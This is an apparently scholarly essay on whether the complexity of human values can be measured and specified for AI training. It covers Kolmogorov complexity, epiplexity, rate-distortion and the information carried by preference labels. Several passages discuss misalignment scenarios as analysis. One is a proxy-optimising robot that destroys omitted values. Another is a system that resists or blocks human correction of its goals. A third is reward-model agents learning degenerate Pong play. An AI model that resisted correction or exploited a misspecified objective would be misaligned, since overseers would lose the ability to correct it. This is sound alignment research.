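To show that K(x) is at most 5,000, you need a 5,000-bit program that prints x, which anyone can check by running it. You can search for better bounds by running all short programs for one step, then for two steps, and so on. Shen proves that an estimate made this way never rises and eventually reaches K(x). But you can't tell when it has reached K(x). An estimate of 5,000 might be final, or it could fall to 300 when a slow 300-bit program halts and prints x.

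For V, someone would also have to confirm that the program ranks futures as V does. In the discussion of *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, the size of the 8-gigabyte model gave an upper bound on the number of bits needed to specify whatever conception of goodness that model contains. Compressing the model further would lower the bound.

A lower bound is much harder to establish, because it has to rule out every shorter program, including those that are still running. In the early 1970s Chaitin proved that mathematics can establish only small lower bounds. His theorem concerns formal theories, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic or set theory, whose axioms and rules are precise enough for a program to list everything that follows from them. If all of a theory's theorems are true, there is a constant c such that the theory can't prove that any particular string has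 complexity greater than c.

The proof uses Berry's idea again. A program can list the theory's theorems until it finds one of the form "K(x) > 1,000,000", then print x. The program contains only the axioms, the rules, the number and a few instructions. If it is shorter than a million bits, the theory can't have such a theorem, because the program would find it and print a string that no program that short can print.

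Even better mathematicians would need stronger axioms to overcome this limit, and those would help only to a limited extent. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) explains that a true theory can't prove that a string's complexity exceeds the theory's own by more than a fixed constant. You could add "K(V) > 1,000,000" as an axiom, but you would have to write V into it and would still need a reason to believe it.

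Shen roughly estimates that c is at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory and language. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts it at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. The LessWrong estimate of K(V) starts at 10^8 bytes, or 800 million bits, which is far too large for anyone to prove as a lower bound. The 1,000-byte specification in Arbital's example is 8,000 bits, which falls between the two estimates of c. Chaitin's theorem may leave room for a proof that K(V) is more than 100 bits, but the proof would have to rule out about 2^101 programs.

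*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that, for any consistent theory of this kind, an algorithm can compute a number c such that the theory cannot prove that any specific string has complexity above c. It also shows that no algorithm can always produce a string whose complexity is above c.

### How strong the evidence can be

The complexity-of-value thesis is that K(V) has a large lower bound. Yudkowsky concedes that he has no proof that every short principle must fail. If that bound is above c, Chaitin's theorem implies that standard mathematics can't prove it. Defenders have to rely on probability or on the failure of attempts to find a short description.

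Probability can provide extremely strong evidence about a string's complexity. In Shen's example, someone tosses a fair coin a million times and writes down the results. Counting the short programs shows that the chance of this string having a complexity of 100,000 bits or less is below 2^−899,999. No reasonable person would doubt that its complexity is more than 100,000 bits, although nobody could prove it. But this confidence comes from knowing how the string was produced. We don't know anything comparable about V, which is why the count of short programs was weak evidence that V is incompressible.

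A failed search for a short description of V is stronger evidence that none exists if the search would probably have found one. Suppose you start with a 50% chance that V has a short description. If philosophers would have had a 90% chance of finding it by now, their failure lowers your probability to about 9%. If they would have had only a 10% chance, their failure lowers it only to about 47%.

A 90% chance might be reasonable for principles such as "maximise pleasure", which people can state, understand and test against examples, but it is much too high for an arbitrary 1,000-bit program. For example, a pseudorandom generator can stretch a secret 256-bit key into a million binary digits. If these generators are as secure as cryptographers believe, no feasible test can distinguish the digits from coin tosses. Every practical attempt to compress the digits without the key would then fail,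 even though a program containing the generator and the key would be far shorter than a million bits. Those failures would therefore not be evidence that the digits were complex.

Failed attempts therefore mainly support the claim that V has no short description that people could find and recognise. This claim is weaker than the claim that K(V) is large. It is close to Yudkowsky's truth condition, under which a short specification counts only if people can reliably know that it works.

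### Programs that take too long

Yudkowsky himself describes how K(V) could be small. A tiny program could find human values by re-running evolution, though his truth condition excludes such a program. The Arbital page describes it as a Turing machine with about 100 states that picks out one humanlike species from a hundred billion.

If this machine uses two symbols, its table takes about 1,730 bits to write down. The table has 200 entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and either one of 100 next states or an instruction to halt. That makes 2 × 2 × 101 = 404 possibilities, or about 8.7 bits per entry. The 1,000-byte specification in Arbital's example is more than four times as long as the table, while choosing one species from a hundred billion takes only about 37 bits.

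A commenter in the bottleneck discussion claims more generally that, with unlimited computing power, a few bits would be enough to work out human values, because simple physical laws ultimately generated both the brain's reward function and everything people learn from. That may be too few, because a program that simulated the universe from those laws would have to locate people in it, and choosing one planet from 10^24 takes 80 bits. If the laws involve chance, the program might also have to record how chance events turned out, which takes one bit for each event with even odds. Nobody knows how many such events shaped human values.

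If either suggestion is right, K(V) is small, but developers couldn't run the short program. They need a description that produces answers in a reasonable time, and every such description might be long.

Time-bounded complexity, Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. It falls towards K(x) as t increases. Unlike K(x), it is computable, because you can run each program for at most t steps. This also removes Chaitin's obstacle, since checking every shorter program proves a lower bound. Checking them all is rarely practical, though. Running every program of up to 100 bits would take about 80 trillion years at a billion programs per second.

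The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a variant without a fixed limit. As Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff explain, it adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length:

Kt(x) = min over p of [ length of p + log₂(steps p takes to print x) ]

Doubling the running time therefore adds only one bit. If the 100-state machine took 10^100 steps, its running time would add 332 bits, for a total of about 2,060. It would need roughly 2^6,270 steps to reach the same total as a fast specification of 8,000 bits. So if Yudkowsky's machine exists, V could be simple by Levin's measure but complex under any time limit that a real computer could meet.

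### Separating structure from noise

Neither measure separates what someone could learn from an object and what is noise. A record of coin tosses is complex by both measures, although it contains nothing to learn. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that counts only the structure a learner with limited computing power could extract. They call it epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

Let X be a random source of data, usually a whole dataset. Consider every program P that can assign a probability to each possible dataset within a time limit T. The cost of using P is its own length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its predictions:

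cost(P) = |P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

Let P* be the program that minimizes |P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]. Its length, |P*|, is the epiplexity of X. The other term, E[log₂(1/P*(X))], is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part of X that remains unpredictable.

For example, suppose a 10,000-bit program can reduce a dataset to 600,000 bits, while a 50,000-bit program can reduce it to 580,000. The totals are 610,000 and 630,000 bits, so the shorter program gives the smaller total. If no other program gives a smaller one, the epiplexity is 10,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 600,000.

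Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. A repeating pattern has little epiplexity and little entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator counts as almost entirely noise to anyone without the key, even though a short, fast program produces it.

Their main example of structure is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The rules of chess take a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is short, yet the trained networks have tens of millions of parameters and play better than any person. By Kolmogorov's measure the networks contain little information, since a short program could repeat the training. An even simpler program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, but the search would take far too long. Finzi and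 colleagues conclude that the computation itself produced the information in the networks.

V may have arisen from simple laws, through evolution and human culture, just as AlphaZero's strategies arose from the rules of chess. If so, a developer who wanted V without repeating that process might need a description millions of times longer than the laws.

### Estimating epiplexity

Nobody can search every program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much they learn. A network's loss is the number of bits it needs to encode the next piece of data, given its current predictions. The simpler estimate adds up the gap between the loss and its final value throughout training. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 3 bits per token (a word or part of a word) over a million tokens. The gap shrinks from 2 bits to zero, averaging 1 bit per token, so the estimate is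 a million bits. The estimate is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once.

This method is only a heuristic, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the result needn't be an upper bound itself. A more rigorous method trains a second network on data generated by the first, and counts the bits needed to send those data to someone who has a copy of the second network at each stage. This gives an actual description of the trained network, but typically takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler estimates are usually several times larger, although the two methods often rank datasets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally provides a low-compute signal for each batch of data, which developers would need to train a network on epiplexity directly.

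Datasets with equally simple origins differed greatly in the experiments. In one experiment, networks had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates by a cellular automaton, whose rule is a table of eight bits. Rule 15 produced little structure and little noise, rule 30 produced only noise, and rule 54 produced both structure and noise.

Networks also learned more structure from chess games when they saw the final position before the moves, because they had to work out how the players had reached it. After further training, these networks solved puzzles as well as networks trained in the usual order, and were better at judging which side was ahead. Text had more epiplexity than chess or images. Images had the most total information, but over 99% of it was noise.

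These estimates depend on what training finds, and training can miss a much shorter description. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) proves that some ways of measuring the description length of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, are asymptotically optimal. This means that as the network's resources grow, the shortest combined description of the network and the data becomes as short as under any comparable code, up to a constant like the one in the invariance theorem.

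They then tested one of these measures on a simple task, deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. A transformer they built by hand took about 870 bits and was always right, even on sequences unlike those in the training data. One they trained from a random start to minimise the same measure took about 2.8 million bits, and was right on all the training data but on only 60% of the unfamiliar sequences. Training had failed to find a description more than 3,000 times shorter. A large trained network is therefore weak evidence that its task has no short description, and the same would apply to a network trained on human values.

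### The time limit as a free parameter

We could apply epiplexity to V by letting X be pairs of possible futures and Y a person's verdicts on which future is better. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version that counts only the program for predicting Y from X. If the person answers carelessly one time in ten, most of those errors count as entropy and don't make the person's values look more complex. The definition can also take an existing language model as given, as K(V|W) does.

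But someone has to choose the futures, the number of verdicts and the time limit. The amount of data can make a large difference. Finzi and colleagues derive a formula for the epiplexity that remains when computing power is no longer the constraint. With their constants for text, it gives about 9 × 10^10 bits, or 11 gigabytes, for a trillion tokens. Ten times as much text would have about five times the epiplexity. If some program computes V within the time limit, this growth should eventually stop for V. With enough verdicts, that program saves more bits in describing them than its own length adds, and further verdicts don't justify a longer program.

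The time limit is harder to eliminate. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls a related measure "inherently observer-dependent", because a learner with a larger budget can encode more of the structure in its environment. More computing can also reduce the number. In another experiment with rule 54, epiplexity at first rose with the computing budget, as networks learned more shortcuts for predicting the final row. Beyond a certain budget, working through the updates in stages became the better method, and epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because the network had learned the simple rule and no longer needed the shortcuts.

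V might drop similarly if a learner could simulate physics from the beginning. Finzi and colleagues think much simpler programs for natural data may exist at that extreme, but that no physically possible observer could run them. A realistic time limit excludes these programs and Yudkowsky's evolution machine.

Realistic time limits still range from a second on a phone to a month in a data centre. If the shortest usable description of V has nearly the same length under all of them, the choice of limit hardly matters. Nobody has measured this for human values, and the result for rule 54 is a reason not to assume it. The reference language also matters more once there is a time limit. An interpreter adds steps, so a program that finishes just in time in one language may finish too late in another.

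Using the computing budget of the system that has to learn V would make the choice less arbitrary. This suits the argument about training, which is about what a particular learner can work out from its evidence. But N would then depend on the learner as well as on V, so two systems with different budgets could need different numbers of bits for the same values.

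## How close a match must be to count

K(V) is the number of bits needed to reproduce V exactly, including its evaluations of futures that nobody will ever face. Yudkowsky's truth condition allows some departure from V. The number of bits needed then depends on how large a departure is allowed, so we need a curve of bits against allowed departure instead of a single number.

### A curve in place of a number

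Let d(V, S) be a distance that measures how far a specification S departs from V, and let e be the tolerance. Then

R(e) = min over S of { K(S) : d(V, S) ≤ e }

R(e) is the length of the shortest program that comes within distance e of V. If only V itself is at distance zero, R(0) is K(V). R(e) never rises as e grows, and it is close to zero once e is so large that almost any program will do.

R(e) can be finite even when V has no program. If V includes a weight whose digits go on forever and follow no rule, no program computes V exactly, but a short program can output the weight to within a thousandth.

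Shannon's rate-distortion theory describes this trade-off for messages from a random source. The rate is the number of bits, and the distortion is the distance. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* covers the version for a single object, such as V. De Rooij and Vitányi's *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* adds side information, which is anything the sender and receiver both already know, such as that grass is green. If the side information is a world model W, the curve becomes R(e|W).

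The view that V has a short description for a reader who already has W depends heavily on the tolerance. If W contains only an approximation of V, V′, then a pointer to V′ is enough when V′ is within the tolerance. When V′ is just outside, the description must also include corrections, which could take far more bits. Two people who agree about W and V could therefore give very different figures for N if they set different tolerances.

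Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove a limit on how steeply the curve can fall. Loosening the tolerance enough to double the number of strings a description could stand for saves at most about one bit. Within that limit, every decreasing shape is approximately the curve of some string. Their proof assumes that the distance measure meets a few mild conditions. The share of wrong digits meets them, but lost value may not.

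In one of their examples, the curve has a long flat stretch. For a string of a million digits, the figures would be roughly these:

| Share of digits that may be wrong | Bits needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 732,000 |
| One in six | 82,000 |
| One in three | 82,000 |
| One in two | Almost none |

Tolerances of one error in six and one in three would give the same number of bits. If V's curve had a similar plateau and every reasonable tolerance fell on it, N would be nearly a single number. Nobody has drawn V's curve, so we don't know whether it has a plateau.

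A bend in the curve can also separate a pattern from noise. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe an experiment in which researchers added random specks to a simple picture of a cross. Reproducing the speckled picture exactly took about 3,100 bits. At about 250 bits, the best approximation was a clean cross with only three wrong pixels, and further bits mostly described specks. These lengths come from an ordinary compression program, so they are upper bounds. If V were similar, most of the bits in K(V) might describe accidents of people's tastes, and a much shorter program would contain everything they care about.

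But the distance determines which details count as unimportant. For sound files, engineers choose a distance that hardly penalises the loss of inaudible frequencies, because they know what people can hear. To choose a distance for V, we would have to know which errors matter to people, which is part of the information V is supposed to contain.

Suzuki and Wang (2026) face a similar choice in describing AI systems. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, they prove that a completely faithful description of a system that performs well in a complex environment must be long, and they recommend explaining only the parts that matter for the application.

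### Three distances

Suppose there are a million possible futures and V gives each a score from 0 to 1. A specification S gives the same scores, except that it gives the top score to one future that V considers worthless. There are at least three ways to measure how far S is from V:

- **Average disagreement** is the average difference between the scores over some set of cases. Over all the futures it is one in a million. Over the cases that people ordinarily judge, it is probably zero, because the worthless future is unlikely to be among them.
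- **Worst-case disagreement** is the largest difference for any future, which here is 1.
- **Optimisation loss** is the value lost when a powerful system brings about the future that S scores highest. The system picks the worthless future, so everything is lost.

A small average disagreement therefore guarantees very little about optimisation loss, but a small worst-case disagreement does limit it. If the scores never differ by more than e, the loss is at most 2e. For example, if S is never wrong by more than 0.05, it gives a future worth 1 a score of at least 0.95. The system will choose a future with at least that score, and that future must be worth at least 0.90.

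The reverse doesn't hold. If S wrongly gave 0 to one good future and was right about the rest, its worst-case disagreement could be very large, but a system that followed S would choose another good future. Being accurate about every future can therefore take more bits than preventing loss.

Average disagreement is a reasonable measure for a system that answers everyday moral questions. For a system that could reshape the world, optimisation loss is closer to what people fear, but it depends on what the system can bring about as well as on V and S.

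### Missing bits and lost value

People sometimes measure closeness in bits of description instead. In LessWrong's *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3* (2010), the commenter timtyler suggested that the directive to have as many grandchildren as possible comes fairly close to human values. SilasBarta replied that an approximation should come "within 10 or so bits" and that this directive was perhaps 500 bits short. When timtyler objected that 10 bits is practically nothing, SilasBarta explained that being 10 bits short means having narrowed the possibilities to 2^10, or 1,024, equally likely candidates.

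The number of missing bits determines how many candidates are left, but not how much they differ. Timtyler's example of a detail that nobody cares about was whether Jim prefers strawberry or raspberry jam. If ten missing bits record the jam preferences of ten people, any of the 1,024 candidates will do. But if one of the bits records whether to maximise or minimise the score, half of the candidates have the worst possible future as their goal.

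A shortfall of 500 bits could likewise be harmless if it concerned only the jam preferences of 500 people. We can tell without counting bits that the grandchildren rule is a poor approximation, because many people choose to have few children or none, and a system that enforced the rule would override that choice.

The programs for V and its exact opposite can differ by only one instruction, and two specifications with entirely different code can recommend the same futures. The tolerance therefore has to be stated in terms of value or judgements, not bits of code.

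### Twenty weights

Suppose V consists of twenty factors, such as friendship and freedom, each with a weight between 0 and 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that stating a weight to a precision of 0.1 lets a system achieve 90% of what is possible for that factor, a precision of 0.001 lets it achieve 99.9%, and so on.

At a precision of 0.1, each weight has about ten possible values and takes log₂10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so twenty weights take about 66 bits. At a precision of 0.001, the same twenty weights take about 199 bits.

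What this achieves depends on how the factors combine. If value is their average, 66 bits already secure 90% of it. If value is their product, 66 bits secure only 0.9^20, or 12%, while 199 bits secure 0.999^20, or 98%. Working backwards from the share of value that someone insists on gives two points on each of two curves, and a third for comparison:

| Share of value required | Bits if value is an average | Bits if value is a product |
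| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20 | 98 |
| 90% | 66 | 151 |
| 98% | 113 | 199 |

The strictest requirement in the table takes ten times as many bits as the loosest, but halving the permitted error adds only one bit per weight. The table leaves out the bits needed to define the factors. If those definitions took 8,000 bits, the total would vary by only about 2% between the loosest and strictest requirements. The tolerance would matter much more if it allowed a whole factor to be omitted.

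### Reasons to demand a close match

Yudkowsky's best-known example of fragility concerns such an omission. On the Arbital page, he suggests that an AI with only 950 bytes of the 1,000-byte specification may create 0% of the value instead of 95%. For example, it might understand everything about a good life except that someone has to be conscious to experience it. The older wiki entry that refers readers to Arbital compares this to getting nine of the ten digits right when dialling a friend's phone number, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

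The twenty factors can reproduce these figures. If each takes 50 bytes to define, leaving one out shortens the specification by that amount. The omission can leave 95% of the value if value is an average of the factors, but it leaves none if value is their product and the missing factor falls to zero.

The example shows that one particular 950-byte program fails, whereas R(e) concerns the best program of each length. Deleting 5% of the bytes from a compressed photograph may leave a file that won't open, but saving the photograph again at slightly lower quality can make the file 5% smaller with hardly any visible difference. Similarly, a better 950-byte specification might keep the requirement of consciousness and shorten its account of something less important. Fragility is a good reason to worry about errors in a given specification, but we can't infer from it how long the shortest acceptable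 one is.

In an essay on fragility, Carlsmith reconstructs a more general argument. A slightly wrong specification and V tend to give high scores to the same familiar options, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger set, where the two scores may no longer be related. In that case, a future's having the highest possible score on the wrong specification is no evidence about its value, and it should be expected to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith says the argument isn't conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the scores stop being related. The 2e bound shows that this can't happen if the specification is nearly right everywhere, so the argument requires large errors somewhere among the unfamiliar options.

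*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that leaving out something a person cares about can produce this kind of failure. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot a proxy goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing its score on that goal. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because the robot can always gain by taking resources from it.

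That isn't necessarily a disaster. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of wellbeing you name, however low, the robot eventually pushes the person below it. The condition about changing the world holds, for example, if three things are true:

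- The benefit of more of each attribute, relative to its cost in resources, never rises and shrinks towards zero.
- The benefits of different attributes simply add up, and so do the costs.
- The cost of a little more of any attribute never falls below some fixed positive amount.

In the model's example, a website recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's wellbeing, and value is the sum of the scores on these four attributes. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Value eventually falls below where it started, whichever two attributes the designers include in the proxy.

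The loss depends on how low the scores of the omitted attributes can go. Suppose no score can fall below zero. The best outcome gives each of the four attributes 5, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only two attributes gives each of those about 7.1 and the others zero, for a total of 14.1, so omitting half the attributes loses 29% of the value. If value were the product of the four scores instead of their sum, the same omission would lose all of it, because two of the scores would be zero.

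The theorem also concerns only attributes that the proxy ignores, so it gives a reason to include every attribute that could fall disastrously low, but not to state every weight with high precision.

Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (August 2025) that the value of the future may well behave like a product of several factors. They imagine a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. If five factors each take a random value between 0 and 1, their expected average is 0.5 and their expected product is about 0.03. The factors might include how people treat digital minds, who gets the resources of space and whether people understand what makes a life go well. A society could get one of these badly wrong without anyone in it noticing.

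They also define what a percentage of value means. Extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as an even gamble between those two. They call a future "mostly great" above 0.5 and "near-best" above 0.9. If V only ranks futures, losing 10% of the value has no defined meaning without such a scale. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that if humanity survives, the future will probably be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one.

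The product is a toy model. Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that the target is narrow by comparing moral theories. They call a theory fussy if it counts very few of the likely futures as mostly great. For example, if value is proportional to the resources that people use well, an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

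However, a fussy goal makes N large only if no short program matches it closely enough. The goal of producing as much pleasure as possible is extremely fussy, because nearly every use of resources except the most efficient one counts as a failure. But if pleasure has a short definition, the goal may take very few bits to state, even at a tolerance of zero.

### Reasons to accept a looser one

On some moral views, a future can differ greatly from the best one and still be nearly as good. Carl Shulman raised this possibility in *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3*, after Vladimir Nesov suggested that even a small error in an AI's values might make the future worthless. Shulman asked whether controlling the whole reachable universe would really be a hundred times better than controlling 1% of it. If additional resources add less and less value, a small share might provide most of what people want.

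Nesov replied that giving V a small weight is different from changing V slightly. An AI that devotes 1% of its resources to exactly what people value may create a wonderful future with that 1%, while one that devotes everything to a slightly altered V may give the original no weight. Diminishing returns make the 1% share more acceptable, but they don't help if pursuing the altered goal produces nothing that people value.

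Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude in the Forethought essay that most views on which value has an upper limit are still fussy. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that its value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If good and bad things have separate limits, one star system's worth of bad things among 10^22 stars can be enough to keep the future from being mostly great.

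The exception is a view that subtracts the bad from the good before capping humanity's own contribution at a low level. They find it implausible because it would count a future as mostly great if it contained a million galaxies of misery, enough good things to balance them exactly, and one small utopia. The objection is serious, but their survey covers only theories that can compare every pair of futures. Someone who can't compare some futures might accept many of them without ranking them.

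Disagreement among people is another reason to doubt that the match must be very close. Yudkowsky's examples of fatal errors include leaving out boredom, which could lead to one ideal experience repeated forever, and leaving out contact with reality, which could leave everyone in a simulation. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would accept such futures. If small differences in values are fatal, the argument seems to apply to most people as well as to AIs, because each person's values would be nearly worthless by everyone else's standards. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than that, even with complete power over the future.

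If he is right, R(e) could be much smaller than most people's K(V). If the tolerance were wide enough to accept anyone's considered values, R(e) would be at most the length of the shortest specification of any one person's values. For example, if one person's reflection led to a 500-bit principle and another's to a billion bits of attachments, 500 bits would be enough to meet that tolerance.

People live with each other's values in a world that nobody has had the power to optimise as a whole. Their tolerance shows that average disagreement on ordinary judgements is small or bearable, but it is much weaker evidence about optimisation loss. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then separate. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they would build very different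 universes.

The tolerance can be looser if the optimisation is weaker. Under the specification that gives the top score to one worthless future in a million, a system that searches all the futures always chooses that one. A system that draws 100 futures at random and picks the highest-scoring one encounters it only about once in 10,000 tries. The program and V are the same in both cases, but the expected loss from that error is about 10,000 times smaller for the weaker system. The weaker system will probably also miss the very best futures.

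People may also be able to correct a poor specification before it does much harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot can waste resources, since it could destroy something valuable for a tiny gain before the person reacts. But if the robot reduces one attribute only to increase another, and the proxy includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, small changes are guaranteed to be improvements. The person can then choose a new proxy and repeat the process, as long as the robot doesn't change the world faster than the person can respond.

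They get an even better result if the robot can also leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. A series of proxies, each mentioning only the two attributes that currently matter most and least relative to cost, then eventually leads to the best possible state. No single proxy comes close to V, but the person supplies more information with each new one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone.

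This method also fails if the robot stops the person from changing the proxy. Yudkowsky argues on the Arbital page that an intelligent system has to want to accept corrections, because otherwise it may resist them. The initial specification can be wrong about friendship or freedom for a while, as long as it makes the system want to accept corrections. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to specify that desire.

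## When bits of training signal can be compared with bits of target

The length of a program in bits can be compared with a count of training answers only under particular conditions. Suppose people agree on a language, a time limit and a tolerance, and the program that specifies V is then 8,000 bits long. A developer who collects 1,000 yes-or-no comparisons can't conclude from these numbers alone that training falls 7,000 bits short.

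### Labels, information and length

A yes-or-no label has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so 1,000 labels have at most 1,000 bits. The mutual information between the labels and V is usually smaller than their entropy, because some of the entropy comes from careless answers or from matters unrelated to V. If the labeller tosses a fair coin for every answer, the labels have an entropy of 1,000 bits but carry no information about V. K(V) does not depend on the labels.

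Two kinds of label can have the same entropy but differ greatly in how much a model learns from them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. They would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results with single frames, even though the labeller chooses between two options in both cases.

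Parts of the training set other than the labels can also carry information. In the standard versions of some of these tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues removed that rule because it revealed part of the task without any labels. Similarly, when people compare two written answers, a learner may pick up a lot about human values from the answers themselves.

### A theorem about averages

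There is a real connection between entropy and K. Suppose a random source produces x with probability f(x), and some program computes f. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that

H(X) ≤ Σ f(x) · K(x) ≤ H(X) + K(f) + c

The middle term is the average complexity of the source's outputs. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities, and c depends only on the reference language. For a million tosses of a fair coin, K(f) is tiny, so the average complexity is almost exactly the entropy, which is a million bits.

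The theorem concerns average complexity, and a single object's complexity can be far from the average. For example, a source might produce one fixed 100-bit goal half the time and a sequence of 15,900 coin tosses the other half. Its entropy is about 7,950 bits and its average complexity is about 8,000 bits, but nothing it produces has a complexity near 8,000.

For V, nobody knows of a source. We could invent one that always produces V, and its entropy would be zero even if K(V) were 8,000. The theorem still holds, because any program that computes this source's probabilities has to contain V, so K(f) is also about 8,000. But the upper bound then shows only that K(V) is at most about K(V).

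Grünwald and Vitányi also define information between two individual objects, without probabilities. Apart from a small logarithmic term, the information in a training set D about V is

K(V) − K(V|D)

The subtraction is valid here because both terms are program lengths, and K(V|D) is the number of bits still to be specified. If D contains only 1,000 labels, for questions that a short program could list, it can't contain much more than 1,000 bits of information about V. About 7,000 bits then remain, as the developer feared. But this figure applies to someone who knows nothing except D and has to reproduce V exactly.

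### What a learner needs

For a learner with a prior, we can work out the requirement directly. Let A be the set of acceptable targets, meaning V and everything within the tolerance, and let P(A) be the total prior weight the learner gives them. As in twenty questions, if every answer halves the remaining weight, a fraction 2^−n of the original weight is left after n answers. The learner can stop when everything left is acceptable, which can't happen while the remaining weight is greater than P(A). It therefore needs

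n ≥ log₂(1/P(A))

An ideal learner can get close to this number if the available questions separate acceptable targets from the rest. Questions with one likely answer eliminate fewer candidates on average, although an unlikely answer can eliminate far more than half. Unreliable labels also raise the number. If the labeller is right nine times in ten, each label supplies at most 0.53 bits.

Suppose the acceptable targets have a prior weight of 2^−50. The learner then needs 50 bits, or about 95 of these unreliable labels, even if K(V) is 8,000. The developer's 1,000 comparisons would be enough even if each supplied only a twentieth of a bit.

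The learner needs K(V) bits if the prior gives each candidate a weight of 2^−K and only an exact match is acceptable. If K(V) is 8,000 bits, P(A) is 2^−8,000 and the learner needs 8,000 bits. If the tolerance is looser, the shortest acceptable program is R(e) bits long and contributes a weight of 2^−R(e) to P(A). Other acceptable programs add to that weight, so the learner needs at most R(e) bits, and about ten fewer if there are a thousand acceptable programs of that length.

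The prior can make a much larger difference. Grünwald and Vitányi give a theorem that limits how far any computable prior f can favour a particular target. In bits, it amounts to

log₂(1/f(V)) ≥ K(V) − K(f) − c

Suppose K(V) is a billion bits and an untrained learner's prior takes a million bits to describe. To identify V exactly, the learner needs about 999 million more bits, so a few thousand labels won't be enough.

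However, all of the learner's training data counts towards that total, including the enormous amount of text used in pretraining. After pretraining, the learner's prior depends on weights that might fill 6.4 × 10^10 bits, so the right-hand side of the inequality could be negative and set no minimum. V might then be very probable, as it would be for a learner with a short pointer to it, but the inequality doesn't guarantee this. The argument that training supplies too few bits is therefore strong for an ignorant learner that has to match V exactly, but it can fail completely for one that already has a lot of information about people.

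### Simple and probable

Defining the complexity of V as log₂(1/P(A)) could save the argument by making N and M the same kind of quantity, but the claim that complex values need a lot of training would then be true by definition. Barnett and Gillen come close to this definition when they call a goal complex if the training algorithm's biases don't favour it.

Carlsmith warns against this usage, which he calls "trivial simplicity". In his example, each of a thousand people in a town is equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about one half, so it takes about one bit of evidence to establish. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" is less probable, so it takes more. Calling the first hypothesis simpler would only mean that it is more probable. Occam's razor is the substantive claim that hypotheses that are simple by some independent measure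 are more likely to be true.

The definition also separates N from the arguments for the complexity-of-value thesis. Frankena's list and the count of short programs are reasons to think that V has no short program, but they are reasons to think P(A) is small only if the learner's prior follows program length. Carlsmith mentions evidence that neural networks favour simple functions even before training, but says he hasn't investigated it in any depth. Even if he had confirmed it, pretraining could change which goals are probable.

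### Labels that miss the difference

A large number of labels can also be too few to determine the whole target. In Arbital's example, the labelled data leave 50 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification ambiguous, which Yudkowsky calls "very bad".

Suppose a million labels all concern everyday choices, and 2^400 candidates agree about those choices but differ about how to treat minds that can be copied. The labels might have an entropy of a million bits and determine the other 7,600 bits of the specification. But if answers about everyday choices don't help predict answers about copied minds, the labels carry no information about the last 400 bits. Another million labels of the same kind wouldn't add any, whereas a single question about copied minds could supply a full bit. Longer training on the same labels wouldn't help either, because processing a signal can't increase its mutual information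 with the target.

The learner will still act when it meets a copied mind, and its prior determines how. If nearly all the weight among the 2^400 candidates is on acceptable ones, the ambiguity does no harm. If the weight is spread evenly and few candidates are acceptable, the learner will almost certainly get it wrong. We can't tell which case holds from the number of ambiguous bytes.

Christiano and colleagues saw something similar when they collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. The learner later encountered situations unlike those in the early clips, and its model of the reward captured only part of what mattered. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive volleys.

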